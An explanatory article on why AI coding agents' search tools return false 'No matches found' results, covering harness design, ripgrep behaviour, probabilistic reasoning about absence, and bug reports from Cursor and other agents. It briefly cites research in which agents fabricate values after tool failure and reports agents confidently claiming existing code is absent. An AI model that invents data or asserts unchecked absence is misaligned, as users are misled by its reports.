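# Unreliable search tools in AI coding agents: false empty results, how models respond, and how harnesses detect them

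## What happens when a coding agent searches, and why is an empty result ambiguous?

A coding agent is a language model that works on a software project by calling tools in a loop until it finishes a task. The tools list, search and edit files, and run commands. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code are two widely used examples. A model cannot read a large codebase all at once, so the agent gets most of its information about a project by searching it. Some searches return nothing and show no error even though the code exists. This result looks the same as a correct result for code that doesn't exist, and the agent may rely on it to write new code, delete old code or report a fact to its user.

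### One search, step by step

A language model produces only text, so to open a file or start a program, it has to write a request for a tool call. The harness, which is the program around the model, carries out the request and determines what text the model gets back. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes the harness as the layer that provides the tools and manages the context, which is the text the model is given.

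*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for Codex. The harness sends the model a prompt, and the model replies with either a final answer or a tool call. If the reply is a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle can repeat hundreds of times for one request, and it ends when the model replies with a message to the user.

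Suppose a user asks an agent to add a command-line option that loads settings from a file. The project already has a function for this, `parse_config`, in `src/settings/loader.py`, but the agent has not seen that file.

1. The model writes a tool call: a text search for `parse_config` across the whole project.
2. The harness starts a search program with that pattern and waits.
3. The search program ends. It leaves some printed output, in this case none, and a number called an exit status.
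4. The harness turns this into a tool result, "No matches found", and appends it to the prompt.
5. The model reads those three words and writes a second `parse_config` in `src/cli/config.py`.

The agent's mistake at the end of the example is an ordinary one. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, warns in its guide to large codebases that an agent may write a new utility function when one already exists. The warning concerns agents that edit before they explore, whereas the agent in the example did explore but got a misleading search result.

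Most of the information about the search is lost at step 4. Many coding agents search with ripgrep, a fast text-search program whose manual, Arch Linux's *RG(1)*, lists three exit statuses. Status 0 means ripgrep found a match, 1 means it found no match and had no error, and 2 means an error occurred. The error can be serious, such as an invalid pattern, or minor, such as one unreadable file. Ripgrep therefore distinguishes an empty result from a failed search, but the harness determines whether the model receives that information.

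Harnesses differ in how they report a search that finds no matches. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes the full tool descriptions of a harness built for research. Its `grep_text` tool returns an empty result, not an error, when nothing matches. Its shell tool flags every non-zero exit status as an error, so an agent that runs ripgrep through the shell gets an error flag when nothing matches, though the search itself worked. In Claude Code, the handling depends on the command. According to Anthropic's reference page for its tools, the shell tool accepts status 1 as a valid result from `grep`, `rg`, `find` and a few others. It treats status 1 from any other command as a failure, even from `pgrep`, where it also means only that nothing matched.

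In Anthropic's API, a tool result must identify the call it belongs to, but its content and the `is_error` flag are optional, according to *Handle tool calls*. A result with neither is valid, so a search counts as successful unless some component sets the flag, even if nothing checked that it worked. The model cannot see which directories the program visited, how many files it skipped or whether it stopped halfway unless the harness includes this information in the text.

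### The kinds of search an agent uses

**Text search** scans files for lines that match a pattern, usually a regular expression (a compact notation for text patterns). The classic program is `grep`, and ripgrep is a newer program of the same kind. In an example from the documentation of the code editor Zed, an agent searches for `parse_config\(` to find every call to a function before renaming it. By default, ripgrep skips hidden files, binary files and files matched by the project's ignore rules, and it does not follow symbolic links.

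**File-name search** matches file paths without reading the files' contents. The agent provides a glob, a pattern with wildcards such as `**/*config*.py`, and gets back a list of paths. This search can find files that a content search misses because, in Claude Code, the Glob tool includes files excluded by the project's `.gitignore` and the Grep tool skips them.

Some agents have dedicated tools for these searches, while others run shell commands. According to *Chapter 5* of an online guide to coding agents, Codex has no dedicated search tool and instructs the model to run ripgrep through the shell. Claude Code used to rely on its Grep and Glob tools on all platforms, but on macOS and Linux it now omits them by default, and the model runs `grep` and `find` in the shell.

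**An embedding index** finds code by meaning. Software splits the code into chunks and stores each one as a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It converts the query to a vector in the same way, and the search returns the chunks with the nearest vectors. In an example from Cursor, the question "where do we handle authentication?" leads to a file called `middleware/session.ts` that doesn't contain the word "authentication". Cursor has since dropped its index and searches the files directly, as the company explained in the forum thread *What do you think about Cursor removing the codebase indexing settings?* GitLab's *Semantic Code Search* and Snowflake's *Semantic code search* both offer agents such an index. A nearest-neighbour search usually returns something, even if the nearest match is distant. When it misses the right chunk, it typically returns a list of plausible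 neighbours, which is harder to recognise as a miss than an empty list.

**A language server** is a program that parses the project and keeps track of its symbols, so that an editor or an agent can look up where the code defines `parse_config` and which lines refer to it. Because it works from the structure of the code, it does not count a mention in a comment as a reference. The server has to be running, and Claude Code keeps its language-server tool inactive until the user installs a plugin for the relevant programming language.

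**Web and API search** sends the query over a network to a service that someone else operates. The harness receives a status code and a body of data, but it cannot inspect the index behind them. A success code shows only that the service handled the request, not that the results are correct. For instance, *SilentProbe* (2026) records a service that returns zero rows with a success status when the job-type filter is `internship`.

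### Three causes of one message

"No matches found" can follow from three quite different situations.

The function may be absent. Nobody ever wrote a `parse_config`, the search covered the right files, and the agent does well to write one.

The query may be wrong. Perhaps the project's function is named `load_settings`, or the agent typed `parseConfig`, or it searched only `src/cli`. In each case, the search program did what the agent asked. tianpan.co's *No Results Is Not Absence* (2026) describes a coding agent that declares a module has no tests after searching a directory that does not contain the test folder.

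The tool may also have failed. Suppose the harness stops the search at a time limit, before it reaches `src/settings`, and passes on the empty output as though the search had finished. The agent receives "No matches found" even though its query was correct and the function exists.

Some empty results involve both a wrong query and a failed tool. If the agent searches for `parse_config(` and forgets the backslash before the parenthesis, ripgrep rejects the pattern and exits with status 2. That is the model's error, but a harness that checks only the printed matches adds its own by reporting "No matches found", as Claude Code did with rejected patterns before version 2.1.208. Documented limits also make the causes hard to separate. The `grep_text` tool that Fan and colleagues built skips files larger than 10 MB, and the model is given this limit in the tool's description. If `parse_config`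 is in a 12 MB generated file, the tool has worked as designed, but nothing in the result shows that the limit mattered. Other sources divide the causes more finely; tianpan.co, for example, distinguishes between a search in the wrong place, a malformed query, an index that lags behind its source, and a permission filter that hides records from the account making the query. These distinctions help the person who has to repair the system, but the model receives the same string in each case.

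*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) writes *q* for the user's query and *z* for the data that a tool returns, and defines *V*<sub>*q*</sub>(*z*) = 1 if *z* contains valid and usable data for *q*, and 0 otherwise. With many tools, a reader can make a fair guess at this value from *z*. For example, a weather report with a blank where the temperature belongs is unusable. This is harder with search. Suppose *q* is "does this project have a `parse_config`?" and *z* is "No matches found". The value is 1 if a working search returns *z* because the project lacks the function, but 0 if a broken search returns the same *z* when the function exists. The query and the returned text are identical in both cases. The cases differ in whether the project contains the function, which is what the agent called the tool to find out.

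### Loud, silent, partial and false empty

Four terms cover the ways in which a search can let an agent down.

| Term | Meaning | In the `parse_config` example |
|---|---|---|
| Loud failure | The call fails, and the result carries an error message or an error flag | "Search timed out", with the error flag set |
| Silent failure | The call reports success, but the result does not answer the request | The search runs in an outdated copy of the project and returns lines from there |
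| Partial result | The result covers only part of the request, whether or not it discloses this | The tool lists 100 of 140 matching files, and `loader.py` is number 121 |
| False empty result | The call reports success and no matches for something that exists in the place the agent meant to search | "No matches found", while the function sits in `src/settings/loader.py` |

An explicit error at least indicates that the tool call produced no answer. In an example from Anthropic's guide to tool calls, a weather tool returns a connection error with the text "HTTP 500" and sets `is_error` to true. A language server that cannot start produces the same kind of result in Claude Code.

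The terms overlap. Claude Code's Glob tool stops at 100 files and adds a truncation flag, so the model can recognise the result as partial. Without the flag, it would also be a silent failure. A false empty result is usually a silent failure too, but not when the agent misspells the name. In that case the tool answers the literal request correctly, and the result is false only relative to what the agent meant to find. A true empty result can also mislead. If the agent intentionally searches only `src/cli` and finds no `parse_config` there, the result is correct, but the agent makes an error if it concludes that the project has none. *“Not found” is not “does not exist”* (2026) explains that "not found" describes a query, with its terms, scope and index, so concluding "doesn't exist" goes beyond that evidence.

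Published definitions differ a little. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) uses "silent" much as the table does, for a response that looks successful but does not answer the request. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of scientific tools, calls a failure silent when the call appears successful, the information is incomplete or otherwise insufficient for the task, and nobody adequately discloses the limitation to the user or agent. An undisclosed partial result is therefore a silent failure. The audit also describes a chain from agent to wrapper, API and tool, in which a limitation that goes undisclosed at one link can pass through the rest. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* uses "signalled" and "unsignalled" instead. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) is the most likely to confuse readers because it applies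 "loud" and "silent" to the agent's final answer. An agent that admits the data is unavailable fails loudly, and one that makes up a value fails silently.

### Why a missing match is harder to handle than an extra one

A search can return too much or too little. Had the agent searched for `config` alone, it might have received three hundred lines, most of them irrelevant. They would have used up context, but each would have come with a path and a line number, so the agent could have opened the likely files and found `loader.py` among them. An empty result gives the agent no lines to follow up. *“Not found” is not “does not exist”* contrasts a bare negative with an agent's report of a duplicate at line 240, which anyone can check by opening the file.

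The tianpan.co essay goes further and calls a positive result self-certifying, while it describes a negative one as a claim about whatever lies outside the material searched, which the agent cannot observe. "Self-certifying" is a little strong, since a match may come from a stale index or commented-out code, but opening the file will normally settle the matter. Too many extra matches can also hide the right one, because a harness that truncates long output can cut the line the agent needed.

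In the invented example, little that happens later would expose the error. "No matches found" stays in the prompt because the harness appends new results to the old ones. The second `parse_config` runs, and the agent's tests for it pass. If the agent searches for the name again and the tool still misses `src/settings`, it now finds the new function in `src/cli/config.py`, so the tool appears to work. The duplicate may go unnoticed until the two functions treat the same settings file differently, for instance because the original fills in default values and the copy does not.

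## How strongly does an empty result show that something is absent?

An empty result is evidence of absence, but the strength of that evidence depends on whether the search covered every place the target could be and whether the tool worked. Logicians worked out the coverage condition for databases in the 1970s. Accounting for a tool that may be broken requires probability.

### When "not found" can count as "false"

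An airline's database lists the cities that each flight connects, but not the cities that it doesn't connect. *On Closed World Data Bases* (Reiter, 1977) gives the example of someone who finds no entry for Air Canada flight 103 between Vancouver and Toulouse and concludes that it does not fly that route. This conclusion relies on the **closed-world assumption**, under which anything that the database neither states nor implies is false. Under the open-world assumption, a missing entry leaves the question unanswered.

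The two rules can give different answers to the same query. In another of Reiter's examples, a database covers four teachers, a to d, and records that a and b teach student B. If a user asks who does not teach B, the answer under the closed-world assumption is c and d. Under the open-world assumption, the query returns no names, because no entry states that c or d does not teach B. Databases usually follow the closed-world rule because negative facts far outnumber positive ones, and storing them all may be impractical. But Reiter points out that the rule presumes total knowledge of the domain. In a codebase, "No matches found" therefore proves that there is no `parse_config` only if the search covered every file that could define one.

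*Negation as Failure* (Clark, 1978) studies a related rule for programs that answer queries by looking for proofs. Under this rule, called **negation as failure**, a program can infer "not P" if every possible proof of P fails. Clark showed that the rule is sound relative to a "completed" database, in which the listed ways for a statement to be true are the only ways. *Complete Knowledge Assumption*, a textbook section on artint.info, gives the propositional form. If the database says that *a* holds whenever one of *b*<sub>1</sub>, …, *b*<sub>*n*</sub> holds, the completed version says that *a* holds if and only if one of them does. A new fact can overturn a conclusion reached this way. A proof search that never finishes supports no conclusion, and neither does a file search that hits its time limit.

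An agent can rarely know everything about a system, but it can know every file in one directory. Golden, Etzioni and Weld (1994), in *Omnipotence Without Omniscience*, built a planner for a software agent that ran UNIX commands. After running `ls -a` in `/tex`, the agent stores the file names and a note that the list is complete. When asked whether an unlisted file is in a directory, the agent answers "false" if it has such a note for that directory and "unknown" if it does not. *Knowing When to Yield* (2026) applies the same restriction to an agent in a text-based household simulation. The agent concludes that an object is not in a container only after inspecting the container and receiving a complete listing, and it concludes nothing about other places.

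Some language models have trouble with this distinction even when the prompt spells it out. *ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026) gave six models small sets of facts and rules, and told them whether to treat missing facts as false, as unknown, or as false only for certain properties. In 192 scenarios, the correct answer depended on this instruction. Models got all three versions right in between 18% (Llama 4 Scout) and 99% (Llama 4 Maverick) of these scenarios. In a variant with one complete and one partial source, DeepSeek V4 Flash treated absence from the partial source as proof in 30% of the relevant cases, while Mistral Small treated absence from the complete source as inconclusive in 77%. None of the models ran a real search, so the test measures only how they reason about missing facts.

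A correct rule about coverage does not protect an agent from a broken tool. Golden and colleagues assume that the planner's information is correct. If `ls -a` failed and printed nothing, their agent would record the directory as empty and mark that listing as complete.

### One empty result

Bayes' rule shows how much an empty result should lower the probability that the target exists. Let *p* be the probability, before the search, that the project contains `parse_config`. Let *m* be the probability that a working search misses an existing function, for instance because the agent searched the wrong directory. Let *f* be the probability that the tool is broken and returns nothing for any query.

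If the function exists, the search comes back empty when the tool is broken, which has probability *f*, or when it works but misses, which has probability (1 − *f*)*m*. If the function does not exist, the result is certain to be empty, provided that the tool never returns false matches. Bayes' rule then gives:

P(exists | empty) = *p*(*f* + (1 − *f*)*m*) / [*p*(*f* + (1 − *f*)*m*) + (1 − *p*)]

The numbers from here on are illustrative. Suppose the project's documentation mentions `parse_config`, so that *p* = 0.8, and take *m* = 0.05 and *f* = 0.02. The chance of an empty result for an existing function is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.069. Multiplying by 0.8 gives 0.0552, so one empty result lowers the probability that the function exists from 80% to 0.0552 / (0.0552 + 0.2), or about 22%.

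This drop is large because an empty result from this tool is about 14 times as likely if the function is absent as if it exists. An essay on tianpan.co calls an empty retrieval weak evidence of non-existence. That is too pessimistic for this tool, but the essay is mainly about business systems with lagging indexes and permission filters, where *m* may be much higher. With *m* = 0.5, the same result would leave a 67% probability that the function exists. The prior also matters. If the agent has already seen a file that imports `parse_config`, *p* might be 0.95, and one empty result from the original tool would still leave a 57% probability that the function exists.

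### More queries to the same tool

An agent that doubts an empty result can reword the query and search again. If the misses are independent, a working tool misses an existing function *n* times in a row with probability *m*<sup>*n*</sup>. In the formula for *n* empty results, *m*<sup>*n*</sup> therefore replaces *m*, but *f* stays the same because a broken tool returns nothing every time.

| Empty results for one function | Probability that it exists, if the tool may be broken | Probability that it exists, if the tool is known to work |
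|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% |
| 1 | 22% | 17% |
| 2 | 8% | 1% |
| 3 | 7.4% | 0.05% |
| No limit | 7.4% | 0% |

The second query lowers the probability a good deal, but the third hardly changes it. As *n* grows, *m*<sup>*n*</sup> approaches zero and the probability approaches *pf* / (*pf* + 1 − *p*), which is 0.016 / 0.216, or 7.4%. More queries to the same tool can't push it below that, because a broken tool would return nothing for all of them.

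A **known-answer query** removes this floor. The agent or harness searches for a string it has already seen in one of the project's files. If the tool finds the string, it is not broken in the sense used here, so *f* becomes zero and two empty results leave only a 1% chance that the target is present. A second tool also helps. If it has the same *m* and *f* but fails for unrelated reasons, one empty result from each tool leaves a chance of about 2%, compared with 8% after two from the same tool.

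*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau et al., 2016) shows similar limits in other fields. In one example, several witnesses each pick the same suspect out of a police line-up. There is a 1% chance that the line-up is biased, in which case each witness picks the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not. If guilt and innocence start out equally likely, the probability of guilt never reaches 95%, and it falls after the first few witnesses agree. Honest witnesses make mistakes, so unanimous agreement among many witnesses is more typical of a biased line-up than of a fair one. When repeated searches for the same function return nothing, the probability that it is absent levels off instead of falling, because a working tool would also return nothing every time if the function were absent.

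### Is the tool broken?

Searches for different targets reveal more about the tool. Suppose the agent looks for several functions, each with an 80% chance of existing. A working tool returns nothing for one of them if the function is absent (0.2) or if the search misses it (0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04), a total of 0.24. A broken tool returns nothing with certainty. After *n* empty results in a row:

P(broken | *n* empty) = *f* / [*f* + (1 − *f*) × 0.24<sup>*n*</sup>]

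| Empty results for different functions | Probability that the tool is broken | Probability that any one of these functions exists |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 80% |
| 1 | 8% | 22% |
| 2 | 26% | 33% |
| 3 | 60% | 54% |
| 4 | 86% | 71% |

Each empty result multiplies the odds of a fault by about four. The last column shows the reversal that Gunn and colleagues describe. The first empty result is good evidence that the function searched for is absent. By the fourth, a fault is the most likely explanation for all four results, and the probability that the first function exists has risen back to 71%. An agent that accepted each result separately would conclude that all four functions are absent, and would probably be wrong about most of them.

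Four searches for the same function would not have exposed the fault. The probability that the tool is broken stays below 10% however often the agent repeats the search, because the function's absence would explain every empty result.

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* about search tools that return irrelevant text. They treat one useless result as weak evidence that a source has failed, because a reworded query may succeed, and a long run of useless results as much stronger evidence.

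### What changes when the assumptions fail

**The targets may not be independent.** Suppose all four functions belong to a plugin that the project may never have installed. Either all of them exist or none do, so the four searches amount to one search repeated. The probability of a fault after four empty results is then 9% instead of 86%. Reworded queries can also be dependent. If both queries for `parse_config` cover only `src/cli`, the second adds no evidence, and the probability that the function exists stays at 22%.

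**The fault may not last.** If the tool instead has an independent 2% chance of failing on each call, repeating the query helps. The chance that a match exists is 2% after two empty results and about 0.1% after a third, and it keeps falling with more repeats. But earlier empty results no longer help predict whether the next call will fail. Zhang and colleagues test sources that recover after one to three bad results. They argue that an agent should count the current run of useless results rather than the total, because a useful result shows that the source has recovered.

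**A broken tool may still find some things.** Gunn and colleagues note that the long-run behaviour changes if a faulty test carries a little information. Suppose the broken search misses 90% of the time instead of always, with each miss independent of the others. The probability that the target is present no longer levels off at 7.4%, but the agent needs about twenty empty results to bring it down to 1%. A match also no longer proves that the tool works, since it may come from an outdated copy of the project.

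**A working tool may return false matches.** A search for `config` in a large project will nearly always return something, even if it is only a comment, so an empty result suggests a fault in the tool. If a working tool would return nothing for this query only 1% of the time, a single empty result raises the probability of a fault from 2% to 67%.

**Two tools may share a fault.** If `grep` and ripgrep both run in the same outdated copy of the project, both miss a function that exists only in the current copy. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem in one experiment by giving the agent a backup tool that searches an intact copy of the data.

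A known-answer query has a similar weakness, because it tests only the part of the tool that it uses. *“Not found” is not “does not exist”* describes an agent that searched a chat workspace for an event, found nothing and wrongly reported that the event had never happened. One of its queries put a display name in a field that required an ID, and the service returned an empty result instead of an error. The agent's known-answer query, or control, had succeeded, but it did not use that field. If half of all faults would let the control succeed, the chance that remains in the `parse_config` example after a successful control and two empty results is about 5%, not 1%. The control should therefore use the same filters as the search it is meant to check. Even then, the target may be in a file that the tool normally skips, because a match in one file doesn't show that the tool read the others.

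## How can code search return nothing when the code is there?

A false empty result can arise when the harness starts the search program, when the program chooses files and compares their lines with the pattern, or when the harness turns the output into a tool result. The causes include both faults and surprising defaults.

Manuals and source code document many of these causes, and the rest of the evidence is mostly bug reports from users of coding agents. A good report shows that a fault occurs and sometimes why, for instance by including the result of the same search run in a terminal. Bug reports can't show how often a fault occurs, because people rarely post about searches that worked and can't report false empty results they never noticed.

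### Starting in the wrong place, or not at all

Many agents ship with their own copy of ripgrep, which may be missing or fail to start. The search tool then usually returns an error rather than an empty result. In *Internal Grep Tool Fails*, a Linux user's copy of Cursor lacked the ripgrep binary, and the search tool returned ENOENT ("no such file"). A macOS user got the same error in Cursor 2.5.17 even though the binary was present and ran normally from a terminal, according to *ENOENT for rg when using built-in grep tool*. *Bug Description* (2026) reports that version 0.33.1 of Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, failed to start ripgrep on Windows and returned `spawn EFTYPE`.

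When Claude Code's searches and file mentions don't find files, the bundled ripgrep may not run on the user's system, according to Anthropic's troubleshooting page. The fix is to install ripgrep separately and set `USE_BUILTIN_RIPGREP` to 0.

A search program that does start may run in the wrong directory. Suppose the harness runs ripgrep in `src/cli` instead of the project's root. The command `rg parse_config src/settings` then fails with status 2, because `src/cli` doesn't contain `src/settings`. But `rg parse_config` searches `src/cli`, finds nothing and exits with status 1, like any search that finishes without errors or matches.

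Leaving out the path can also make ripgrep search standard input, the stream through which one program passes text to another, instead of the project files. Debian's copy of the ripgrep manual warns that this stream sometimes exists when it shouldn't. If the harness leaves the stream open and sends nothing, ripgrep waits indefinitely. *Agent shell hangs on rg invocations without an explicit path* describes such hangs in Cursor. If the stream is an empty pipe that the harness has already closed, ripgrep reads no lines and exits with status 1 without opening any project files. Naming a directory, even just `./`, prevents both problems.

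Some tools mishandle the path they receive. A post on Google's developer forum, *[BUG/Windows] grep_search returns false 0 results with absolute file paths (Workaround included)*, describes an agent's search tool that returns zero results whenever its `SearchPath` parameter is the absolute path of a file. According to the post, the agent uses such paths by default, so it concludes that existing functions are missing and then damages working code. The search works if `SearchPath` contains only the directory and the file name goes in a separate parameter, `Includes`. The post advises users to add this rule to the agent's standing instructions. It gives no version number, and the thread has no reply from Google or announcement of a fix.

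In *The built-in "magnifying glass" search tool is either literally broken*, another forum user describes Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro repeatedly getting zero results for text that `findstr`, a Windows search command, then found in the same file. The absolute-path fault could explain this, but the user could not tell whether the tool was broken or the models were calling it incorrectly. The two are hard to tell apart when a tool returns zero results instead of an error for a path it can't handle.

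### Files that ripgrep leaves out

Ripgrep's default filters can cause a false empty result even when the program works as designed. The most complicated of these filters are the ignore rules, which ripgrep reads from `.gitignore`, `.ignore` and `.rgignore` files, the repository's private exclude list and the user's global git settings. A rule that hides a project file may therefore be stored outside the project.

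Suppose a developer adds `settings/` to `.gitignore` to keep a folder of personal settings out of the repository. The rule also matches `src/settings/`, so ripgrep skips `src/settings/loader.py` and the search for `parse_config` returns nothing. Git may still track `loader.py`, because ignore rules don't affect files it already tracks. Arch Linux's ripgrep manual describes this mismatch and says it is unlikely to be fixed. It recommends correcting the ignore rules or searching with `git grep`.

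Ignore rules do not apply to a file that the command names explicitly. In this example, `rg parse_config src/settings/loader.py` finds the function that the project-wide search missed. A test search for code known to exist therefore does not check the ignore rules if it names the file.

The other filters can hide code too:

- **Hidden files.** Ripgrep skips files and folders whose names start with a dot, such as `.github`, where many projects keep their build and test scripts.
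- **Symbolic links.** If a project links to a shared package stored elsewhere, ripgrep does not follow the link.
- **Binary files.** Ripgrep treats a file as binary and stops searching it when it reaches a NUL byte (a byte with the value zero). One stray NUL near the top of a source file can hide everything below it.
- **Unusual encodings.** Ripgrep recognises UTF-16 text only by a marker at the start of the file. Without the marker, a search for `parse_config` fails, because UTF-16 puts a NUL byte next to each of these letters.

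Users and editors can add their own filters. Ripgrep loads extra options from a configuration file if the environment variable `RIPGREP_CONFIG_PATH` points to one, so a developer's personal exclusions can also apply to the agent's searches. The option `--no-config` prevents this. VS Code's *Search Issues* explains that the "Use Exclude Settings and Ignore Files" button controls whether a search in the editor respects the user's exclusions.

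The command `rg -uuu` includes ignored, hidden and binary files in the search, but it needs a separate option to follow symbolic links. It is useful as a second search after a suspicious empty result, but a poor default in a project with large folders of dependencies and build output.

Ripgrep has also had bugs in its filters. The release notes for ripgrep 15.0.0 list several fixes to ignore rules, including one for a commonly reported problem with rules from parent directories. Version 15.2.0 fixed more, according to the August update of the FreeBSD package (Valkonen, 2026, *textproc/ripgrep*). Such bugs can make ripgrep wrongly skip or search files. An agent with a bundled copy gets the fixes only when its maker updates that copy. Cursor 3.6.21, for instance, came with a modified ripgrep 15.1.0.

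### Cursor's search index

The most detailed reports of false empty results concern Cursor's Grep and Glob tools. A setting called "Index Repositories for Instant Grep" makes the agent search a prepared index, separate from the embedding index, instead of running ripgrep on the files. A Cursor employee's reply in *Index Repositories for Instant Grep is broken* confirmed that a search of this index can return nothing without the tool then searching the files directly.

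In Cursor 3.6.21, one user found that the agent's Grep and Glob tools returned nothing for every query, although ripgrep found the files from the command line. The user replaced ripgrep with a small script that logged each call and passed it on to the real program. The agent's searches still returned "No matches found" and the log stayed empty, so Cursor had never started ripgrep. Cursor's staff explained in *Agent Grep & Glob tools return empty for every query* that the index had returned a valid empty result, which did not trigger the fallback to ripgrep. The fallback ran only when the index reported an error, so it did not help when the index wrongly returned nothing.

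Users traced the problem to three project layouts. The dates are those of the Cursor builds.

| Layout | Reported in | Explanation from staff | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A git repository nested inside another | 3.1.10 (April 2026) and 3.7.21 (June 2026) | The tools build their search from the outer repository's git tree | Worked when staff tested 3.23.13 |
| A `.git` folder in a directory above the project | 3.1.17 (April 2026) | The index uses the outer repository, which does not track the project's files | Workarounds: turn off the index or store the outer repository differently |
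| A worktree created by Cursor | 3.3.30 (May 2026) | Confirmed bug, involving the index cache and an index that is not ready | Two fixes in progress at the time of the reply |

**Nested repositories** are common in companies that keep each component of a product in its own repository and collect the repositories in one folder. The fault affected nested repositories that the outer repository did not register as submodules, which are git's way of including one repository in another. The original report, *Agent Grep/Glob tools return zero results for nested Git repository directories*, found that the editor's own search worked on the same files. *Sub-repos are ignored in Cursor index* describes how to reproduce the fault by putting the text `NEEDLE_MARKER` in one file of a parent repository and one file of a repository inside it. The agent's search returned only the parent's file, while ripgrep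 in a terminal returned both. If the text is in both repositories, the agent gets a partial result that looks complete, and it gets a false empty result only if the text is confined to the inner repository.

**A parent `.git` folder** often exists because a developer keeps personal configuration files under version control in their home directory. The user who posted *Agent Grep and Glob tools return zero results for all calls* had this setup. Copying a project outside the home directory made the search work, which is good evidence for this cause. Staff suggested the same cause for the empty log in version 3.6.21, but that user never confirmed it, and one of their observations fits poorly with an explanation based only on the index. Installing a second copy of ripgrep made Grep work for the rest of the session, but Glob stayed broken and Grep failed again after a restart.

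A worktree is an additional working copy of a repository, which lets an agent work on one branch while the user works on another. In *Agent's Grep/Glob tools silently return zero results inside any Cursor-managed Worktree*, the same query found matches in the ordinary copy but returned nothing in the worktree. Waiting more than 15 minutes didn't help, nor did passing the search to a sub-agent. One planned fix gives each worktree its own index cache, and the other makes the indexer signal when it isn't ready so that the tools search the files directly. A user later asked whether the fix was out and got no answer in the thread.

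An outdated index can also make search miss code that exists, and Cursor's staff recommend rebuilding it with the command "Cursor: Resync Index". They also suggest giving the agent a standing instruction to search through the shell. One user found this cumbersome because their permission mode required them to approve every search.

OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, had a similar problem in a folder that held several independent repositories of Java services. Its Grep tool found nothing for patterns that ripgrep found from the terminal. The agent repeatedly claimed that port 9203 was not in the codebase and must be set in Nacos, an external configuration service, although the port was in the project's local configuration files. The folder layout resembles the one that caused the problem in Cursor, but the outer folder here was not a git repository, so the explanation for Cursor doesn't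 directly apply.

### Patterns that match nothing

Search programs use different dialects of regular expressions, and a pattern written for one may be valid in another but mean something else. Suppose the agent wants lines that contain either `parse_config` or `load_settings`. In GNU grep's default dialect, the pattern is `parse_config\|load_settings`. In ripgrep, the backslash makes the bar an ordinary character, so the same pattern matches only lines with the two names joined by a bar. The reverse mistake is to leave the bar unescaped in GNU grep, which then searches for a literal bar. If no line contains that literal text, both programs exit with status 1, which means no matches rather than an error.

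An unclosed parenthesis is less of a risk because ripgrep rejects the pattern with an error, which the harness can pass on to the model. The `--fixed-strings` option avoids both problems by treating the whole pattern as plain text.

A search command may run a different program from the one it names without the model detecting it. The user who logged Cursor's calls to ripgrep also found that the agent's shell ran `rg` as BSD grep, the version of grep that comes with macOS. BSD grep can interpret a pattern written for ripgrep differently.

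Letter case and line endings cause misses that are harder to notice. Ripgrep is case-sensitive by default, so `parseconfig` does not find `parseConfig`. The pattern `parse_config$` matches only at the end of a line, and it fails on files made on Windows, which have an extra carriage return there, unless the agent adds `--crlf`. With PCRE2, ripgrep's optional second pattern engine, a pattern that contains a line break silently matches nothing unless multi-line mode is on. The default engine reports an error for the same pattern.

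*Grep tool not working as exepcted when case-insensitive flag not provided* reports that the agent in Cursor 2.3.21 found text in git-ignored files only when it ran a case-insensitive search, even if the query had the correct case. The case-insensitive option apparently changed which files the tool searched, though it should affect only how the tool compares letters.

Ripgrep itself can miss a match in a file that it reads. Version 14.1.1, released in September 2024, fixed a bug that made it overlook matching lines, according to the changelog. For example, the pattern `(?i:e.x|ex)` should have matched `e-x` but did not. The bug appeared only when several speed optimisations interacted, which made the affected patterns hard to describe. Checking the exit status could not have caught the bug, because ripgrep reported no error.

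### Searches that stop early

A search can time out before it reaches the right file. In Cursor 2.5.26, the Grep tool ignored the path it was given when a workspace had several top-level folders, according to *Agent/Composer Grep tool ignores path parameter in multi-root workspaces*. It searched every folder, which took minutes or timed out, while a direct ripgrep search of the intended folder took about three seconds. If the harness doesn't report the timeout, any function the search hadn't reached looks absent.

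The harness may also fail to detect that a search has finished. *Shell tool hangs indefinitely when running rg (ripgrep) recursive directory search* describes commands that ended in under a second, while Cursor's shell tool waited 30 seconds and then moved them to the background. The output file had no text or exit status. This leads to a false empty result only if the agent takes the blank file for the complete output instead of treating the command as still "running".

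Permission problems usually affect only part of a search. If a sandbox denies access to `src/settings`, ripgrep searches the remaining folders, prints an error message and exits with status 2. The `--no-messages` option hides that message, so the exit status is the only sign of the problem.

A crash gives the harness even less information. Lightrun's *coder code server bug ripgrep giving segfault and quietly making searches fail* describes a bug in code-server 4.5.0, a version of VS Code that runs in a browser. Ripgrep crashed with a memory error, and the editor's searches failed without a visible message. A program that crashes this way doesn't set its own exit status. A Unix shell typically reports 139, so a wrapper that checks only for status 2 would miss the crash.

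Claude Code searches can return too few matches on WSL, the system that runs Linux programs inside Windows. Anthropic's troubleshooting page attributes this to slow file reads across the two file systems. The diagnostic command, `claude doctor`, still lists search as "OK" even then. The page recommends narrowing searches, moving the project to the Linux file system, or running Claude Code directly on Windows.

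### How the wrapper loses the error

A wrapper is the code that runs a search program and converts its output for the model. It receives matches through standard output, messages through a separate stream called standard error, and the program's exit status. The manuals for GNU grep and ripgrep give the same three exit statuses: 0 for a match, 1 for no match and 2 for an error. With the "quiet" option, both programs return 0 if they find a match, even if an error also occurred.

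This short Python wrapper discards the difference between no match and an error:

```python
def search(pattern, path):
    run = subprocess.run(["rg", "-n", "-e", pattern, path],
                         capture_output=True, text=True)
    return run.stdout or "No matches found"
```

If the pattern is invalid, ripgrep writes its complaint to standard error, leaves standard output empty and exits with status 2. The function looks only at standard output, so it returns "No matches found". Claude Code's old fault with rejected patterns had the same effect. Replacing the last line preserves the distinction:

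```python
    if run.returncode == 0:
        return run.stdout
    if run.returncode == 1:
        return "No matches found"
    return f"{run.stdout}\nSearch error {run.returncode}: {run.stderr}"
```

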